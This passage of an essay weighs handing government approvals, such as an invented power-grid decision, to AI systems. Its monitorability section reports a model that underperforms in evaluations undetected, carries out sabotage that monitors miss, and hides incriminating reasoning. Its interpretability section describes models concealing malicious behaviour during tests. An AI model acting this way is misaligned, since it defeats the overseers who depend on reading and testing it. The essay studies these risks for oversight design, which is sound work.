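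Korbak and colleagues call this opportunity fragile. A developer who rewards a model for working that looks sensible may make that working less revealing. Under the answerability argument, the public has a claim to the government's reasons, but a developer who expects newspapers to print the working has a motive to train the model to make it presentable. For that reason, Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on whether to show it to users. The federation could let auditors read the raw working and publish a separate justification, but then the public would have to trust the auditors.

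### A model that reveals less

There is now evidence of that fragility. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026), released with its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September, that Astra is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to put anything incriminating in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks that the monitors missed. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text and thinks the risk may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning, which is what Korbak and colleagues would predict.

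The company points out that these findings come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. But according to the model's system card, a more detailed safety document quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, monitorability also fell in OpenAI's standard evaluations. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that several OpenAI researchers had co-written the 2025 paper that called such monitoring fragile, so the company knew it could lose this ability.

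OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but less so because Astra reveals less in its written reasoning. If the flags depended partly on that reasoning, some of the drop could come from misbehaviour that the reasoning didn't show.

The design of future models may matter more. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' alarm at the model's reported use of looped transformers, which send information through the same layers repeatedly. The experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read the models' reasoning, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Each extra loop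 lets a model take more steps before it has to write anything, so fewer tasks would require it to write out its reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry standard on keeping the reasoning monitorable.

A government that relied on reading an AI system's written reasoning would have to test how much that reasoning reveals about how the system actually reaches its decisions, and repeat the test with every new version.

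### What a look inside can supply

Interpretability researchers look for a model's reasons in the network itself, and sometimes find one. The Anthropic team that studied addition also gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the symptoms of a pregnant patient and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. The researchers found activity inside the model representing pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication they had not named in the question. When they suppressed that activity, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a different illness. They had identified a consideration that led to the answer and shown what would have changed it, which is a large part of following the reasoning.

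However, this was a textbook case, and the researchers present it as a proof of concept. They also report that their method gave no satisfactory explanation for many prompts.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a model's internal states into words. At each layer, the model's state is a long list of numbers, h. J measures how a small change in h affects the final layer, averaged over a thousand sample texts. W is the model's own table for converting its final layer into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Apart from a rescaling step, the lens computes W × J × h. The highest-scoring words are those that this state generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, even if it never produces them.

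The lens has picked up things that models did not write. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read suspicious search results, the lens showed that it had internally flagged them as an attempt to hijack its instructions. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick". During safety evaluations, it sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and suppressing the corresponding states could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had otherwise concealed. This could help with systems that behave well because they recognise a test.

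With such a tool, the engineers could catch some false rationales. If "minister" and "announcement" kept appearing while the system compared the two grids, the engineers would have good reason to search its files for a press release.

The lens still would not show them the argument for the new grid. It might show "cold" and "cascade", but those words could appear whether the system expects cold weather to cause a cascade of failures or expects the design to prevent one. In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that a single token can express. Its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and it misses most of what a model represents. So although a word's appearance is evidence that the system was using that concept, its absence proves little.

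### Judging the argument itself

All this would matter less if the engineers could judge the rationale on its merits. Sometimes they can, as with Claude's sum. A mathematical proof states every premise and the conclusion follows from them, so nothing the author left out can overturn it.

Most arguments for a public decision weigh considerations against one another. "The new grid is cheaper and isolates faults sooner, so build it" is a good argument only if nothing more important counts against the new grid. Suppose 40 considerations of about equal weight bear on the choice, with 25 favouring the conventional design and 15 the new one. A rationale that listed only 12 of the 15 would be accurate but support the worse grid, and checking those 12 points more carefully would not reveal the problem.

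Reviewers therefore have to look for considerations missing from the system's stated reasons. They can list their own considerations before reading the system's, ask the system for the best case against its recommendation, or have a second system argue against that recommendation in a debate. Each method works only if a person or an AI system knows of the missing consideration and raises it.

The engineers can also test whether a stated reason affects the recommendation. If the system's main stated reason is that the new grid isolates faults faster, they can change the input so that it isolates faults no faster than the old one. If the system still recommends the new grid just as confidently, it probably wasn't relying on that reason. The test is imperfect, since a recommendation may have several reasons that are each sufficient, and removing one would not change it. But the engineers could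 test every stated reason, alone and in combination, without looking inside the network.

Even when a stated reason is good enough to support the decision, it matters later whether the system actually relied on it. Someone who believed that Claude adds the way schoolchildren do would look for its mistakes in the carrying. Similarly, if the rationale credits the grid's stability to its batteries but the system's forecast depended on fast messages, the engineers will watch the batteries in the tenth year and miss the messages slowing down. A minister who plans to use the system for the next 50 approvals also needs to know what drives its advice, because she can't predict its next recommendation from a sound argument for one grid.

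The engineers at least know that the grid rationale leaves out whatever led the system to favour the new design, which could be an insight about the controllers or the press release. If the system wrote more persuasively, and every point seemed to favour the new grid, they might never think to ask whether something was missing.

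## Whether people who keep the decision decide any better

Anyone who wants people to keep the grid decision assumes that reviewers will notice what a persuasive rationale leaves out. In the earlier invented example, human planning was safer than the AI system when reviewers caught three in four fatal flaws, but more dangerous when they caught one in four. Hundreds of experiments on people working with AI give little reason to assume the higher figure.

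### People and AI on the same task

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The paper compared the three using Hedges' g, the difference between two average results divided by the typical spread of individual results.

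On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

That average combines two opposite effects. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better. One team of researchers found both effects with AI systems that were right 73 per cent of the time. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with AI, which was still below the AI's own score. At identifying birds, they scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to ignore advice.

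The losses came mainly from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options, as a minister does when approving or refusing a plan. Tasks in which people created something, such as a text or an image, showed a small gain that could be due to chance.

Newer models have not changed this pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the data may contain errors. But the results match those of the 2024 study, which researchers did by hand on almost entirely different experiments.

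For the grid, these findings suggest that engineers who adjust the system's cost forecasts will probably make them worse, because the system is the better forecaster. They provide much less evidence about the approval itself, because nobody knows whether the engineers or the system is better at judging an untried design.

### What an imperfect veto is worth

A reviewer makes an AI system more accurate only if she corrects more mistakes than she introduces. Suppose a system is right 95 times in 100 and she corrects half of its mistakes. Overall accuracy still falls if she overrules more than about 2.6 per cent of its correct answers. If the system is right 99 times in 100 and she still corrects half of its mistakes, the limit is about 0.5 per cent. This helps explain why people so often reduce the accuracy of a system that outperforms them.

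Accuracy is the wrong measure for the grid because it counts all mistakes equally. In an earlier invented example, a sound grid was worth 20 billion euros more than the conventional one, and a long blackout would cost 2,000 billion. Refusing a fatally flawed plan saves 1,980 billion, while refusing a sound one loses 20 billion. Suppose 0.5 per cent of the plans the system recommends are fatally flawed. The engineers catch only a quarter of those and wrongly refuse one sound plan in ten. Their veto raises the share of wrong decisions from 0.5 to about 10 per cent, but it is still worth having because, on average, it saves about 2.5 billion euros per plan by stopping flawed plans and loses about 2 billion by refusing sound ones.

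If the engineers caught only 10 per cent of fatal flaws, their veto would save 1 billion and lose 2 billion. With these figures, they would have to catch about 20 per cent to justify the veto. That is a low rate, but whether they would reach it depends on how carefully they check.

### Why people stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two kinds of error it causes. People may fail to act because the system raised no alarm, or they may follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. An engineer who never tests the controllers in the cold because the system did not list cold as a risk makes the first kind of error. If she runs the test, sees a controller fail and still follows the system's advice to approve the grid, she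 makes the second.

Experts make these errors too, and studies have found that the bias persists even after training and instructions to verify the system's output. In London, police officers supervising a live facial recognition system judged its matches correct three times as often as they were.

Checking is also hard work. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that a review of more than 100 studies found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks. A reliable system makes the effort seem even less worthwhile. Suppose a reviewer spends six weeks checking each recommendation and catches every mistake. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, she finds a mistake about every 14 months. If one in 200 is wrong, she finds one about every 23 years and may retire without finding any. In research described in Knowledge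 at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon likewise argue that more reliable AI makes it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee it.

A written explanation helps only if checking it is easier than doing the task, according to a researcher quoted in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*. In one experiment, people could check an AI system's answer to a reading exercise by studying its explanation or by doing the exercise themselves. The two methods were equally hard, and people tended to accept the answer. The grid rationale has the same weakness, since working out whether its points justify the new design is about as hard as comparing the two designs from scratch.

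### An experiment with new health projects

Explanations can even make people more likely to accept wrong advice. The experiment closest to the grid case used applications to MIT Solve, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology programme that runs competitions for social ventures. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) asked people to use the language model GPT-4 to help screen 48 of the 531 applications to MIT Solve's 2024 health competition. The projects were new, so nobody could look up which ones deserved to go forward.

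The 228 screeners were 72 experts (staff, judges and others connected with the programme) and 156 students and recent graduates. Each screened 10 to 30 applications, with a two-and-a-half-minute timer for each, and passed or failed them on five criteria. The organisers regarded three criteria as factual, such as whether a prototype existed, and two as matters of judgement, such as whether the application was worth an outside reviewer's time.

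Each person was randomly assigned to two of three conditions. In the first, they saw no AI recommendation. In the second, they saw whether GPT-4 would pass or fail the application on each criterion, and in the third, they also saw its written reasons. Lane and colleagues stress that these reasons were plausible narratives and did not reveal how the model had reached its recommendations.

GPT-4 recommended passing 42 per cent of the projects. Screeners passed 68 per cent without its advice, 62 per cent with the advice alone and 57 per cent when they also saw reasons. The effect of the reasons depended on what GPT-4 had recommended:

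| GPT-4's recommendation | Passed without advice | Passed with advice only | Passed with advice and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Fail on factual criteria | 40.7% | 17.8% | 21.1% |
| Fail on matters of judgement | 76.3% | 56.0% | 44.5% |

On matters of judgement, adding reasons moved people a further 11.5 percentage points towards the AI's verdict, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. On other matters, the reasons made no clear difference. The AI's advice influenced experts about as much as it influenced students.

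The researchers compared people's choices with the ratings of outside judges to see whether they were also deciding better. In the working paper, people who saw only the recommendation chose better projects than either of the other groups. A later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reports that both groups with AI advice did better than people alone. In both versions, adding reasons made people follow the AI more often without improving their choices.

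When the AI wrongly rejected a good project, people overruled it 80 per cent of the time if they saw only its recommendation, but 40 per cent of the time if it gave reasons, according to Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, in the ESSEC Knowledge podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*. The AI rejected at most 28 projects, so these figures cover no more than that. The newest version of the study, quoted in Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), attributes the lower rate to people "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

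The experiment is an imperfect guide to the grid decision. The reasons led people to reject more projects and made no difference when GPT-4 recommended a pass, whereas the worst mistake with the grid would be to approve it. The judges' ratings are also only opinions about ventures that may yet succeed or fail. But the reasons influenced people most on questions they could not settle by checking a fact, and whether a continent should risk an untried grid is partly such a question.

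Other studies are more favourable to explanations. The 2024 meta-analysis found that they had no significant effect, while the 2026 one found that people gained more from AI when it explained its answers. They may have gained by following the AI more often, which raises scores when the AI is more accurate than its users, rather than by checking its work better. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes research in which people found AI-written stories about a model's predictions more convincing than technical explanations in about nine cases out of ten. The stories often improved their understanding of the model but did not affect whether they agreed with it. A ministry would have to test whether a rationale helps its own reviewers find mistakes.

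### Hearing only the AI's case

The reasons in the MIT Solve experiment were short texts, with no follow-up discussion. A system is more persuasive when a reviewer can discuss the grid with it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In most of these, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a persuader.

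The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved their listeners 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI systems moved listeners 4.6 points further than that. In a separate test, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. An AI system raised donations by about 21 pence per person, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

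The AI's advantage seems to have come from the number of claims it made. It wrote 294-word replies in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Listeners mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and the two were about equally persuasive.

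An engineer who spends an afternoon questioning the grid system may therefore come away convinced because it could always produce another argument, so her conviction would be weak evidence that the plan is sound. She would know far more than the people in these experiments and could test some of the claims, but her knowledge may not fully protect her, because the AI's lead over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among listeners who knew more about the issue.

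Arguing with an AI system may not help either. According to State of AI, a field study of more than 70 management consultants found that when they challenged a language model's answer, it produced more material supporting the answer instead of revising it.

Someone should therefore put the case against the plan to the same reviewer. In the debate experiments described earlier, a single AI adviser did not make people more accurate, but two opposing advisers did. The ministry could also limit the number of claims the system makes, perhaps to ten, and check each one before hearing the next. A delay might also help. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted listeners again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a delay would not help much if the minister had already announced her support for the grid, because changing her mind would be awkward.

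### The reviewer at the end of the chain

Green thinks that human review can make matters worse. He examined 41 policy documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that people cannot reliably provide the oversight described. The promise of oversight still reassures officials and the public that even a flawed system is safe to use. When the system does harm, the blame falls on the junior employee who approved its output, although senior officials chose the system. He argues that if officials distrust an algorithm enough to want people to overrule it often, they should improve it or stop using it.

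One of his examples is a ruling on COMPAS, the risk-assessment tool. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult it in sentencing provided that it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use one that never does. The same objection would apply to a minister who defended her approval of the grid by saying she would have approved it anyway.

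Some of Green's own evidence is positive. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. American judges did worse. They often detained people whom an algorithm had recommended releasing, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, is more concerned with when reviewers get involved. By the time they see a result, others have decided what the system should optimise, which data it uses and how it weighs competing aims. He calls holding people accountable for visible results, when the important choices came earlier, the "oversight fallacy". The ministry made its mistake at that earlier stage, when it forgot to ask about restart time. Reviewers who compared the finished plan with the ministry's request would have found that the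 plan met it exactly.

Santoro argues that before governments use a system, they should set limits on what it may optimise, which data it may use, when it must refer a decision to people, and when people must review it or shut it down. Such limits would help with problems somebody foresees, but nobody at the ministry had thought about restarting. A reviewer at the end who asked an unexpected question might still have caught the omission. His argument is a good reason to involve people at the start, but it doesn't justify removing the final human review.

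### Two and a half minutes or a whole year

Defenders of human review can reply that most of these experiments tested quick, repeated judgements by individuals. The MIT Solve screeners had two and a half minutes per project, and the conversations about policy typically lasted about 14 minutes. People asked to spot fake hotel reviews could not visit the hotels. The grid engineers, by contrast, would have a year, a large team, and the means to test a controller in a freezer. The 2026 meta-analysis slightly supports this reply, because crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, benefited less from AI than other participants.

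The reply shows that the government should not treat the average results as a forecast for the grid. But it does not show that a long review would catch more fatal flaws, since these experiments did not test long reviews. Long scrutiny can also miss a fatal flaw, as it did for eleven years with Kempe's proof.

A long review also gives people more opportunities to rely on the system they are reviewing. The engineers might ask it to summarise the documents in the first month and, by the sixth, have it run their simulations and draft their questions. Forty people could sign a final report that contains little anyone has checked independently.

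### Making a review worth having

The engineers could write down their own judgement before they see the system's advice. Several MIT Solve screeners asked for this in interviews, but the experiment did not test it. Without advice, people in the experiment passed 76.3 per cent of the projects that GPT-4 marked as failing on matters of judgement, but only 44.5 per cent when they saw its reasons. Once people have read the reasons, nobody can recover what they would have thought without them. A written first judgement would preserve this and show the ministry how often the advice changes people's minds.

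An independent second team could catch what the first one misses. MIT Solve normally has two people screen each application separately, and they meet only if they disagree. If each of two grid teams caught half of all fatal flaws, and their successes were independent, together they would catch three-quarters. If both began with the system's rationale, they might look in the same places and miss the same flaws. The second team should therefore work from the plan itself and run its own simulations. In one of the earlier debate experiments, combining several people's judgements raised accuracy, which suggests that extra reviewers can help even when each is unreliable.

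Dividing the work may help more than having people check everything the AI does. In the 2024 meta-analysis, only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, too few to show an effect. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI divided the work, though Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the division may not be the cause. For the grid, the system could forecast costs and loads without the engineers adjusting its figures. The engineers could decide what the grid must be able to do and try to make it fail.

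All of this takes time, which organisations often expect AI to save. Undark's *Are We Offloading Critical Thinking to Chatbots?* (2025) describes a Microsoft survey in which workers who were more confident in AI reported less critical thinking. One worker said they used AI to save time and "don't have much room to ponder over the result". Among MIT Solve screeners who had seen the AI's reasons, those who clicked around the application more were more likely to overrule a factual rejection. They may have clicked more because they already disagreed, so this does not prove that extra time improves decisions. But if a ministry uses the system to shorten its review, the engineers will probably check less.

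Reviewers also need the authority to refuse a plan, and a reason to use it. The ministry could give them practice plans containing known flaws and reward them for finding the flaws. If they found 5 of 20 flaws, their catch rate would be 25 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 9 to 49 per cent. In the earlier example, the veto was worth having only if reviewers caught at least 20 per cent of flaws, so the ministry would need more practice plans to be confident that they did. Even then, the measured rate might be too high, because people can plant only flaws they have thought of.

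Green wants governments to gather evidence of this kind and submit it for public approval before they adopt a system. He would reject any system if nobody can show that human oversight of it works. For the grid, the government would also need to keep a fully costed conventional plan ready. Without one, a refusal could leave the federation with no new grid for years, so the engineers would feel pressure to approve a design they did not trust.

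## How AI is used in infrastructure approvals and government decisions

There appears to be no public case of an authority letting an AI system give final approval for a major project. Governments mostly use AI to search old documents, write drafts and look for gaps in them. These uses belong to the first of the four steps from information to final decision. But how close governments are to delegating decisions in practice depends on how much time, staff and legal freedom their officials have to disagree with a system.

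### A reactor document in one day

The US Department of Energy (2026) announced in March that an AI tool had produced a 208-page nuclear licensing document in one day. A team would normally need four to six weeks. Experts had already prepared a safety analysis of a generic gas-cooled reactor for the department's own approval process. The tool, Gordian, made by the company Everstar, converted that analysis into the form that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects for commercial reactors.

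According to Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), the tool retrieves passages from the experts' documents and writes text that cites them, which makes it less likely to invent facts. Experts also wrote instructions for each step that specify what every section must contain and how the tool should check its own work.

The 208 pages were one chapter of an application, and the expert who reviewed them thought they were about as good as an ordinary first draft. The tool also had some trouble telling safety limits from operating ranges. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reactor's coolant normally runs at up to 750 degrees and becomes dangerous above 900. An application that gave 900 degrees as the top of the normal range would leave the operators no safety margin, and a reviewer could easily miss the mistake because the figure appears in the source documents.

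The comparison with four to six weeks overstates how much time the tool saves, because the one day covers only generating the text, not writing the instructions or the expert's review. Experts can reuse the instructions, so later chapters should take less effort, but someone still has to review each new document. At a hypothetical rate of 40 pages a day, an expert would need more than a working week to review 208 pages carefully.

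The department plans to have a second AI system compare drafts with NRC guidance, and it is developing a way to grade how much confidence Gordian's work deserves. It describes the division of labour as "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate". This is reasonable as long as the experts read the drafts. If they read only the grade, people would be signing a safety analysis that one AI system had written and only another had checked.

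### What writing an application is for

In a report for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, Guerra and Khlaaf argue that people promoting AI tools for nuclear licensing misunderstand the purpose of licensing. They say the documents are meant to ensure that those responsible for a reactor's risks understand and control them. British nuclear regulators have an explicit principle that operators must demonstrate "effective understanding and control of the hazards". An operator who simply bought a finished safety analysis might not understand the hazards it describes.

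An engineer who wrote the grid's safety analysis herself would have been more likely to notice the missing operators than one who received a fluent chapter and corrected a few figures.

Guerra and Khlaaf also expect mistakes. A language model can write text that looks compliant but contains subtle errors or omissions, which automation bias makes reviewers more likely to miss. Checking the text properly might take longer than writing the application without AI. They cite an experiment in which experienced programmers were 19 per cent slower with AI tools from early 2025. They also cite a 2025 NASA review that found no solid evidence that language models can produce sound safety arguments.

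This part of their case is out of date. They also rely on a test in which GPT-4o answered fewer than half of a set of factual questions correctly, but newer models have replaced GPT-4o, and Gordian works from source documents. Their argument about understanding is still relevant because it would apply even to a tool that never made a mistake.

They also worry that someone could tamper with a model or its training data to make an unsafe plant look safe, and that people who want to build nuclear weapons could get sensitive reactor designs from the AI companies that hold them. The Department of Energy's demonstration avoided this second problem by using openly available documents. Its next phase, a pilot with real safety analyses from willing companies, will need a secure system.

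The department's general case for the technology answers some of these objections. The department says experts remain responsible for the result, and a spokesperson told Nuclear News that Gordian can find missing or inconsistent information that several rounds of human review might miss. This ability seems the most valuable, and it doesn't conflict with Guerra and Khlaaf's main argument. An engineer who writes the application herself and then receives a list of possible gaps still understands the application, and may come to understand it better. But the department intends to have AI write the drafts and experts refine and review them, which is the arrangement Guerra and Khlaaf object to.

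### Eighteen months to decide

The NRC also faces a deadline under an executive order of 23 May 2025, which directed it to take "no more than 18 months" to reach a final decision on an application to build and operate a new reactor of any type. Guerra and Khlaaf, who quote the order, object that the limit applies whether or not the design has a safety record. A regulator would ordinarily want more time to review a design that has never been built than a familiar one.

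The order is one of several changes that they think weaken the regulator. In February 2025 the White House gave its budget office oversight of rule-making at previously independent agencies, including the NRC. Under an agreement from that October, the NRC will concentrate on new risks, such as design changes, when it reviews a reactor that the Department of Energy has already approved. The NRC would then rely on the safety work of a department that is also promoting faster licensing.

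AI drafting does little to help the NRC meet the 18-month limit, because companies write their applications before they submit them. It could make the limit harder to meet. If it doubled the number of applications and the NRC kept the same staff, each application would get half as many hours of review. The obvious remedy would be to let AI do some of the reviewing.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* lists the AI uses that the agency is introducing or developing. They include writing first drafts of documents, summarising meetings, preparing for inspections, and helping to review licence renewals and requests to raise a reactor's output. Flanders, the agency's chief AI officer and the plan's author, presents all of these as support for staff, who would continue to make the decisions.

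One use of AI listed in the plan is reviewing "Nth of a kind" advanced reactors, which repeat a design that someone has already built or licensed. This is a sensible place to start because the NRC can check the AI's work against earlier reviews. The plan also mentions custom tools for advanced reactor reviews, without limiting them to repeat designs. If a design were new, the NRC would have no earlier reviews of it to use for this check.

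The NRC intends to measure its progress in productivity, adoption, workforce, data, governance, innovation and public confidence. None of these categories is about whether staff who use AI catch more or fewer mistakes in applications. An agency could do well on productivity and adoption while its reviews got worse, and it would find out only if it also tested the quality of its reviews.

### Drafting environmental reviews

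Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), American agencies must study the environmental effects of major federal actions, including many permits for private projects. The largest studies, called environmental impact statements, can take years. The Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) developed DraftNEPABench with OpenAI to test whether AI agents can write parts of these statements.

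PNNL's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* describes how nineteen experts in fields such as biology, geology, engineering and law created 102 tasks from environmental impact statements published by 19 agencies. An AI agent receives detailed instructions for one subsection, finds the facts in several reference documents, and writes a draft that cites its sources so an expert can check them. The agents were originally built for writing software, which also involves searching files and revising a draft in steps. Anurag Acharya, who led the research, called the results promising but said the systems still require human oversight.

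A test like this can show whether an agent finds facts and reports them accurately. It is weaker evidence of how the agent would handle new kinds of projects, because the original authors had already worked out which effects mattered and which documents described them. The 102 cases also average only about five per agency, so an agency that wants to use such a tool should run many more tests on its own work.

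PNNL has also built a searchable collection of past reviews, which contains more than 120,000 documents according to Edwards (2026) in *PNNL, OpenAI Partner on DraftNEPABench to Advance Environmental Review Drafting*. An official who can quickly find every earlier review of a power line through a wetland is probably better informed than one who remembers three of them. Because she can also read the old reviews herself, she defers very little to the AI.

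### A law that makes approvals harder to undo

On 3 December 2026 President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which rewrites much of the federal permitting process. CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* reports that labour unions, clean energy companies and fossil fuel groups supported it, while many environmental groups and Native American tribes opposed it.

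The law keeps the limits of one year for a shorter environmental assessment and two years for a full impact statement. But agencies now need the project sponsor's approval to extend these limits, and sponsors can ask a court to enforce them, as the National Law Review explains. After the environmental study is published, agencies that took part in it generally have 90 days to decide on the remaining permits, and other agencies have 120. Nuclear authorisations are exempt from the 90-day and 120-day deadlines, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026).

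Agencies that miss deadlines can also face travel restrictions. Cato Institute's *America's Private Sector Is Ready to Build* (2026) analyses the version of the law that senators introduced in September, under which the head of an agency more than 60 days late could not travel more than 25 miles from the office on official business. Cato, which favours the law, reports that over half of agencies' environmental reviews miss their deadlines.

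Courts can now do less about a faulty review. Opponents generally have 150 days to bring a challenge. Foley & Lardner's *Congress Passes BAAJA* (2026) reports that for claims under NEPA, only people who commented on the project and allege direct harm may sue. If they win, the court sends the decision back to the agency to correct, but the approval stays in force and construction can continue. Judges can still grant preliminary injunctions for some violations of other federal laws.

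The law also makes it much harder for the government to change its mind. Once a project with a non-federal sponsor has all its federal permits, agencies generally may not revoke, suspend or reopen them. National Law Review's *Diving into BAAJA* lists six exceptions:

- a court order
- a material breach of the permit or violation of the law
- fraud, concealment or material misrepresentation
- urgent harm that new information has revealed
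- a request from the permit holder
- action under any applicable law or regulation

The agency has to prove that an exception applies. If the agency acted in bad faith, the permit holder can also recover 25 to 50 per cent of its development and construction spending.

Supporters of the new federal permitting law wanted to stop presidents from cancelling projects they dislike, as Democratic presidents did with the Keystone XL oil pipeline and Trump did with offshore wind. In KSUT's *New federal permitting law will have environmental consequences in Colorado* (2026), Heidi McIntosh of the environmental law group Earthjustice says the law sets approvals "in stone", even if new science raises doubts about a project or the original decision was unlawful. She thinks it encourages the government to push out approvals whether or not they are legal.

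"In stone" is too strong, because the law has exceptions, and the last one could turn out to be very broad. But the exception for new information is narrow, because the harm must be "immediate, specific, urgent, substantial, and proximate". Suppose a private company were building a grid like the federation's under this law, and in the third year engineers found that its controllers skip their delay in extreme cold. A continental blackout might not be possible until the tenth year, after the old control rooms had closed. The agency would struggle to prove that the harm was immediate, even though the third year would be a much better time to stop the project.

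An agency could reduce this problem by writing stages into the permit, for example by requiring the company to halt if a pilot region fails a winter test. A company that carried on would be in breach of the permit, which is one of the exceptions to the protection. This only works for dangers the agency anticipates. The protection also does not cover projects that a federal agency sponsors, so a government that built the grid itself would be freer to stop.

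### Whether faster approvals mean more AI

The law has little to do with AI in decision-making. According to Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026), the bill as introduced included AI training in its definitions of the data centres that must pay for their own power supply. Greenberg Traurig describes a separate provision for data standards that would help agencies automate reviews and exchange information. The energy regulator must also write rules on the role of automation in studying how new power plants connect to the grid. Summaries of the law's main provisions by Foley & Lardner and the National Law Review (2026) do not mention any power for an AI system to approve or refuse a project.

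The claim that the law will make agencies rely more on AI is therefore a plausible inference. Agencies now have firmer deadlines, and Beveridge & Diamond's *Using AI In NEPA Analysis And Permitting* (2025) notes that many had already cut staff while the administration was asking them to review projects faster. In an April 2025 memorandum, the president told them to "make maximum use of technology" in permitting. Officials with a 90-day deadline and half their former colleagues will probably use a tool that can draft a chapter overnight.

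But the law also reduces the amount of work. Fewer projects need a federal environmental review, agencies can reuse reviews by states and tribes, and they have to consider fewer alternatives. Some agencies may therefore meet their deadlines without AI. An agency that cannot finish its checks in time could also meet the deadline by refusing the permit.

Refusing a permit also carries risks. Sponsors of many kinds of energy project can sue an agency that, as part of a pattern of disparate treatment, denies permits in bad faith or delays them unreasonably. They may win 50 to 100 per cent of the expected construction cost. These conditions are strict, so an honest refusal should be safe, but a cautious agency lawyer may not want to test that in court. People harmed by a mistaken approval have less time to sue and weaker remedies than before. An official who is unsure therefore has more reason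 to approve, and she could point to an AI system's recommendation if the approval went wrong.

The law makes it more likely that AI will be used heavily for drafting, and it gives officials who receive a favourable recommendation less reason to resist it. It isn't evidence that any agency has handed a decision over to AI, and it came into force too recently for anyone to have measured its effects.

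### A minister made of software

Albania's government has given an AI system a higher title than any other government has. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, a virtual assistant from the state's online services portal, as minister for public procurement, and promised that it would free public tenders from corruption. But the president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so a human politician remained answerable for it. The title alone did not give the software the power to award contracts.

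Diella's authority in practice depends on whether officials may depart from its assessments and how often they do. Even if they never do, procurement is an easier case for delegation than the grid. A government awards many similar contracts, so auditors can compare them, and losing bidders have a strong motive to look for mistakes. Choosing a contractor also comes after someone has decided to go ahead with the project.

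In April 2026, the United Arab Emirates set a target of running half of its government services on agentic AI, which can carry out a series of steps on its own. The share of services run by AI is a poor measure of how much power a government has given away, because renewing driving licences and approving a nuclear power station could each count as one service. A state could automate every routine renewal without delegating any high-consequence decisions. It could also delegate its most important decision while automating little else.

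### What the law requires of a human decider

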